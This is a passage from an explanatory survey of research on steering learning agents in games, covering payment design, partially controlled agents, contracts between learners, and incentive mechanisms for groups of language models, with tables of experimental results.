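| Game and target | On target, 10,000 rounds | On target, 10 million rounds | Cost per round, 10,000 rounds | Cost per round, 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoners' dilemma:** both stay silent | 85% | 99% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| **Volunteer's dilemma:** all three volunteer | 60% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
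| **Shared pasture:** two farmers graze 10 sheep each | 41% | 98% | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| **Rock-paper-scissors:** rock against paper | 34% | 88% | 1.7 | 0.40 |

In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to save everyone from a loss of 10, and those who do not volunteer gain 1. On the shared pasture, each farmer would graze 12 sheep in equilibrium, which is more than would maximize their joint income.

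Rock-paper-scissors took longer because a player who chooses rock against paper already gets the worst payoff the game allows, so the designer cannot make that player's other choices any worse. The designer must also improve the payoff at the target, then gradually withdraw the change while the players keep choosing the target out of habit. Ma and colleagues also tried a designer who could only declare wins and losses, choosing between them at random so that the average payoffs matched the intended ones. The results were almost the same, with 35% of rounds on target after 10,000 rounds and 88% after ten million.

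Commuters, unlike programs, cannot play ten million rounds. Three of the four groups were on target in no more than 60% of their first 10,000 rounds, and 10,000 daily commutes take more than 27 years. A hostile designer can also use the method to lead players to an outcome that harms them. Ma and colleagues leave defenses against this to future work.

### The smallest change to a game with many steps

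In a Markov game, the players' actions determine their current payoffs and which situation, or state, they face next. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) considers two-player zero-sum Markov games in which a designer can change the payoffs but not how actions lead from one state to another. The designer wants a chosen pair of strategies to be the only equilibrium. If the designer succeeds, players who learn by any reasonable method will approach that equilibrium on average.

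A designer can make a chosen pair of mixed strategies the unique equilibrium only if both players mix the same number of actions in each state. If one player mixed three actions and the other only two, there would be too few equilibrium conditions to determine the three probabilities, so other mixes would also be equilibria. When the numbers match, the designer can succeed as long as the limits on payoffs allow the game value it wants.

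The method quickly finds the smallest change to the payoffs. It first solves an optimisation problem with linear constraints that make the chosen strategies an equilibrium. It then adds a tiny random multiple of a game like rock-paper-scissors, which almost certainly removes any other equilibria. On a laptop, it handled games with 512 actions per player in about ten seconds. This is consistent with the hardness results of Brill and colleagues, because their designer can change only certain cells and does not know in advance what mix of actions the players should use.

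One example adds fire and water to rock-paper-scissors. Fire beats rock, paper and scissors, water beats fire, and rock, paper and scissors all beat water. In equilibrium, players choose fire and water a third of the time each and the other three a ninth of the time each. A designer who wants a simpler game, in which players choose all five equally often, only has to raise the stake from 1 to 3 when water meets fire. Water then wins a larger stake against fire, but players choose it less because their opponents choose fire less.

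The best change also depends on how the designer pays. Changing the published stake for water against fire alters two cells by 2 each and costs 4 once. If the designer instead has to cover the difference whenever water meets fire, the expected cost is 0.16 per round. When the target involves no randomness, the designer can often avoid such running costs, as in the redesigned prisoners' dilemma.

### Controlling some of the agents

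A designer who cannot change any payoffs may still control some of the players, as when a city chooses routes for some of the traffic. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) begins with robots from different companies that share a warehouse. Everyone benefits if the robots return their tools, but a company can save time by programming its robot not to. The designer programs some of its own robots to punish those that don't return their tools.

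In a numerical example, two robots that follow the rules get 2 each when they meet. A cheat gets 10 from a robot that follows the rules, but −5 from one that punishes. Cheating therefore gains 8 against a rule follower and loses 7 against a punisher, so it lowers a robot's average payoff if punishers make up more than 53% of the robots it might meet. If all the companies know this, nobody cheats and the punishers have no one to punish.

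A better rule may reduce the number of punishers needed. In a second example, two robots that follow the rules get 0 each, and two thirds of the robots must be punishers. A different rule tells one robot in each pair to give way, which gives it −10 and the other 10. Each robot still gets 0 on average, but a cheat now gains an average of 2.5 per meeting instead of 10, so only one third of the robots must be punishers.

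These results assume that the other companies know about the punishment and plan for it. Brafman and Tennenholtz also studied a designer who controls a "teacher" and wants a learning program, the "student", to cooperate in a repeated prisoners' dilemma. The student gets the following payoffs:

| | Teacher cooperates | Teacher defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Student cooperates** | 10 | −13 |
| **Student defects** | 13 | −6 |

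The simpler of two students keeps a running average of what each action has earned and usually chooses the action with the higher average. It does not see what the teacher does. Defecting always earns the student more in a single round, so the teacher can only make cooperation look better by predicting the student's action. If the teacher matches the action the student is about to take, the student gets 10 from cooperating and −6 from defecting.

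A teacher that knew exactly how this student learned could bring the student's cooperation rate close to 100%, as long as the student did not choose too randomly. Finding the teacher's best strategy took 12 hours on a computer of the time. Tit-for-tat, in which the teacher copies the student's last action, doesn't require knowing how the student learns, but it worked poorly because the punishment came one round late, when the student might already be doing something else.

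The other student, a Q-learner, remembers what both players did in the last round and takes future payoffs into account. Tit-for-tat achieved almost 100% cooperation with this student if the student experimented enough. To see why, suppose the student cooperates half the time and values the next round at 90% of the current one. Cooperating earns an average of −1.5 now and 11.5 in the next round, when the teacher cooperates in return, for a discounted total of 8.85. Defecting earns 3.5 now but −9.5 in the next round, for a discounted total of −5.05.

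Brafman and Tennenholtz varied the payoffs and the weight on the future to test this explanation. The cooperation rate was almost always below 20% when the calculation favoured defecting, and usually above 65% when it favoured cooperating by more than 4. Between those ranges, the calculation predicted the rate poorly. When the student experimented little, tit-for-tat did worse and a second Q-learner was a better teacher. Giving the student a longer memory slowed its learning.

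In another experiment, two agents pushed a block for 10,000 rounds, and each preferred to let the other push hard. Two learning agents made only 7,618 hard pushes out of a possible 20,000. A teacher that always pushes gently can teach the student to push hard, but that yields at most 10,000 hard pushes. A teacher that pushed gently at first and then switched to pushing hard worked much better. The student could then have earned more by pushing gently, but it had learned to expect little from doing so and rarely tried. A no-regret learner would eventually have noticed that pushing gently earned more.

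### Designers who have to learn too

The designers discussed so far knew the players' payoffs, how the players learn, or both. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer who knows the payoffs but not the learning rule. The players choose their next strategy using only their current strategy and the latest rewards, as people who give most weight to recent experience might. The designer can practise on simulations but gets only one attempt with the real players.

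In one test, the designer had 500 steps to get two players to hunt stag, without knowing whether they learned slowly or quickly. Huang and colleagues compared three plans, one of which starts with no assumption about how fast the players learn and updates an estimate as they play.

| Plan | Success, slow learners | Cost, slow learners | Success, fast learners | Cost, fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
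| **Made for slow learners** | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| **Made for fast learners** | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| **Updates its estimate** | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A designer who overestimates how fast the players learn usually fails, while underestimating it only wastes money. The plan that updates its estimate mostly avoids both problems. But a designer who cares much more about success than cost would do better to assume slow learners from the start, because that plan almost never failed.

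Players may also learn more slowly when the designer pays them well, which prolongs the payments. Huang and colleagues simulated ten agents, each of one of three types, so there were 59,049 possible groups. Some agents were greedy and learned more slowly once payments passed a certain level, so smaller payments could not distinguish them from the others. A designer who chose payments to expose the differences identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while one who varied payments at random needed more than 300. The first designer then did nearly as well as one who had known the types from the start.

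A designer who does not know the payoffs can learn them by offering payments and watching how the players respond. Suppose a hunter's partner always chooses hare, and the hunter switches to stag when the payment promised for stag rises above 3. The designer learns that hare is worth 3 more to that hunter than hunting stag alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that a designer can learn every player's payoffs to any desired precision in this general way, whichever no-regret methods the players use. The number of rounds needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. The designer can then steer the players to an equilibrium it has chosen.

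*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) adapts this approach to games with several moves and private information. The designer sends recommendations in some rounds and uses the others to test the players' preferences. The players can tell the two kinds of round apart, so what they learn during a test need not distort how they respond to advice. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives a method for very large populations in which the designer also doesn't know how people's actions change their circumstances. The designer has to pay people to try unfamiliar actions, but the average cost beyond that of holding them at the target shrinks to zero over time.

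### Contracts between learning agents

The agents can also arrange the payments themselves. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) study reinforcement learners, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive. Before acting, the learners can agree on binding contracts to transfer reward to one another. If they can see everything that happens and write detailed enough contracts, every equilibrium in which they also act sensibly after unexpected moves maximises their total reward.

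A contract takes effect only if the agents agree to it, unlike the unilateral promises in Jackson and Wilkie's two-player games, which can destroy an efficient outcome. In the public-good game, two players get a total of 4 if both contribute, but neither contributes without a contract. If one player can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, that player will propose that both contribute and demand nearly all of the 4, so the result is efficient but unequal.

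Agents that learn by trial and error may not find such an equilibrium, because they have to learn which contracts to accept while still learning how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore developed a training method that led to high total rewards in several social dilemmas.

People who hand their decisions to learning agents may also want to change how those agents interact. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), each player can have its no-regret agent pay the others for certain actions. The paper calls a game stable if, over enough rounds, no player gains by being the only one to offer payments.

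A language model can help design rewards. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a model that wrote rewards for pairs of reinforcement learners and received measurements of the incentives those rewards created. The model found better rewards with the measurements than without them in all three test tasks. In one task, a supplier had to pass ingredients to a cook. When only the agent that completed a step got credit for it, the average score fell by more than 65 points to 0.4, because the supplier no longer had enough reason to help. The tests covered only pairs of agents and one language model, and the researchers had to design the measurements separately for each task.

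### Incentives for groups of language models

Language models can read a description of a new incentive and respond to it without further training, so researchers can test many incentives on the same agents. *CoopEval* (2026) combines four kinds of mechanism with four social dilemmas and six models. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), all the models in that study defected in every dilemma when no formal mechanism was in place, and letting agents talk is not enough because promises are easy to make and nobody can verify them.

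*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested five mechanisms on six models in 1,535 scenarios, with four styles of wording for each mechanism. The mechanisms raised the models' scores for choosing what was best for the group by 4 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. However, the researchers introduced each mechanism by adding text to the prompt, and one of the four styles had a heavy moral tone, so the models may have responded partly to a hint about how they should behave.

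Good design is still necessary when models write their own contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and so should not give away their owners' money, even for a good cause. The agents performed poorly when their positions were unequal, which is also when a contract has to specify who compensates whom.

A group of models may cooperate without responding to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests for this with a game in which a group risks a loss unless enough members contribute. The researchers vary the risk, include choices that no self-interested player should make, and pair each model with partners whose behaviour is fixed, so that they can calculate its best response exactly. If a model contributes the same amount whatever the risk, a designer cannot steer it by changing the risk.

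It is also unclear what would count as paying a language model. Experimenters usually pay human participants real money according to their results. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that models cannot receive such payments and might not want them if they could. It suggests other ways to change how useful cooperation is to the model, such as repeating the interaction or letting agents build reputations. Researchers could also change what a model expects of other agents by showing it records of their past behaviour or by training it on documents written for the purpose.
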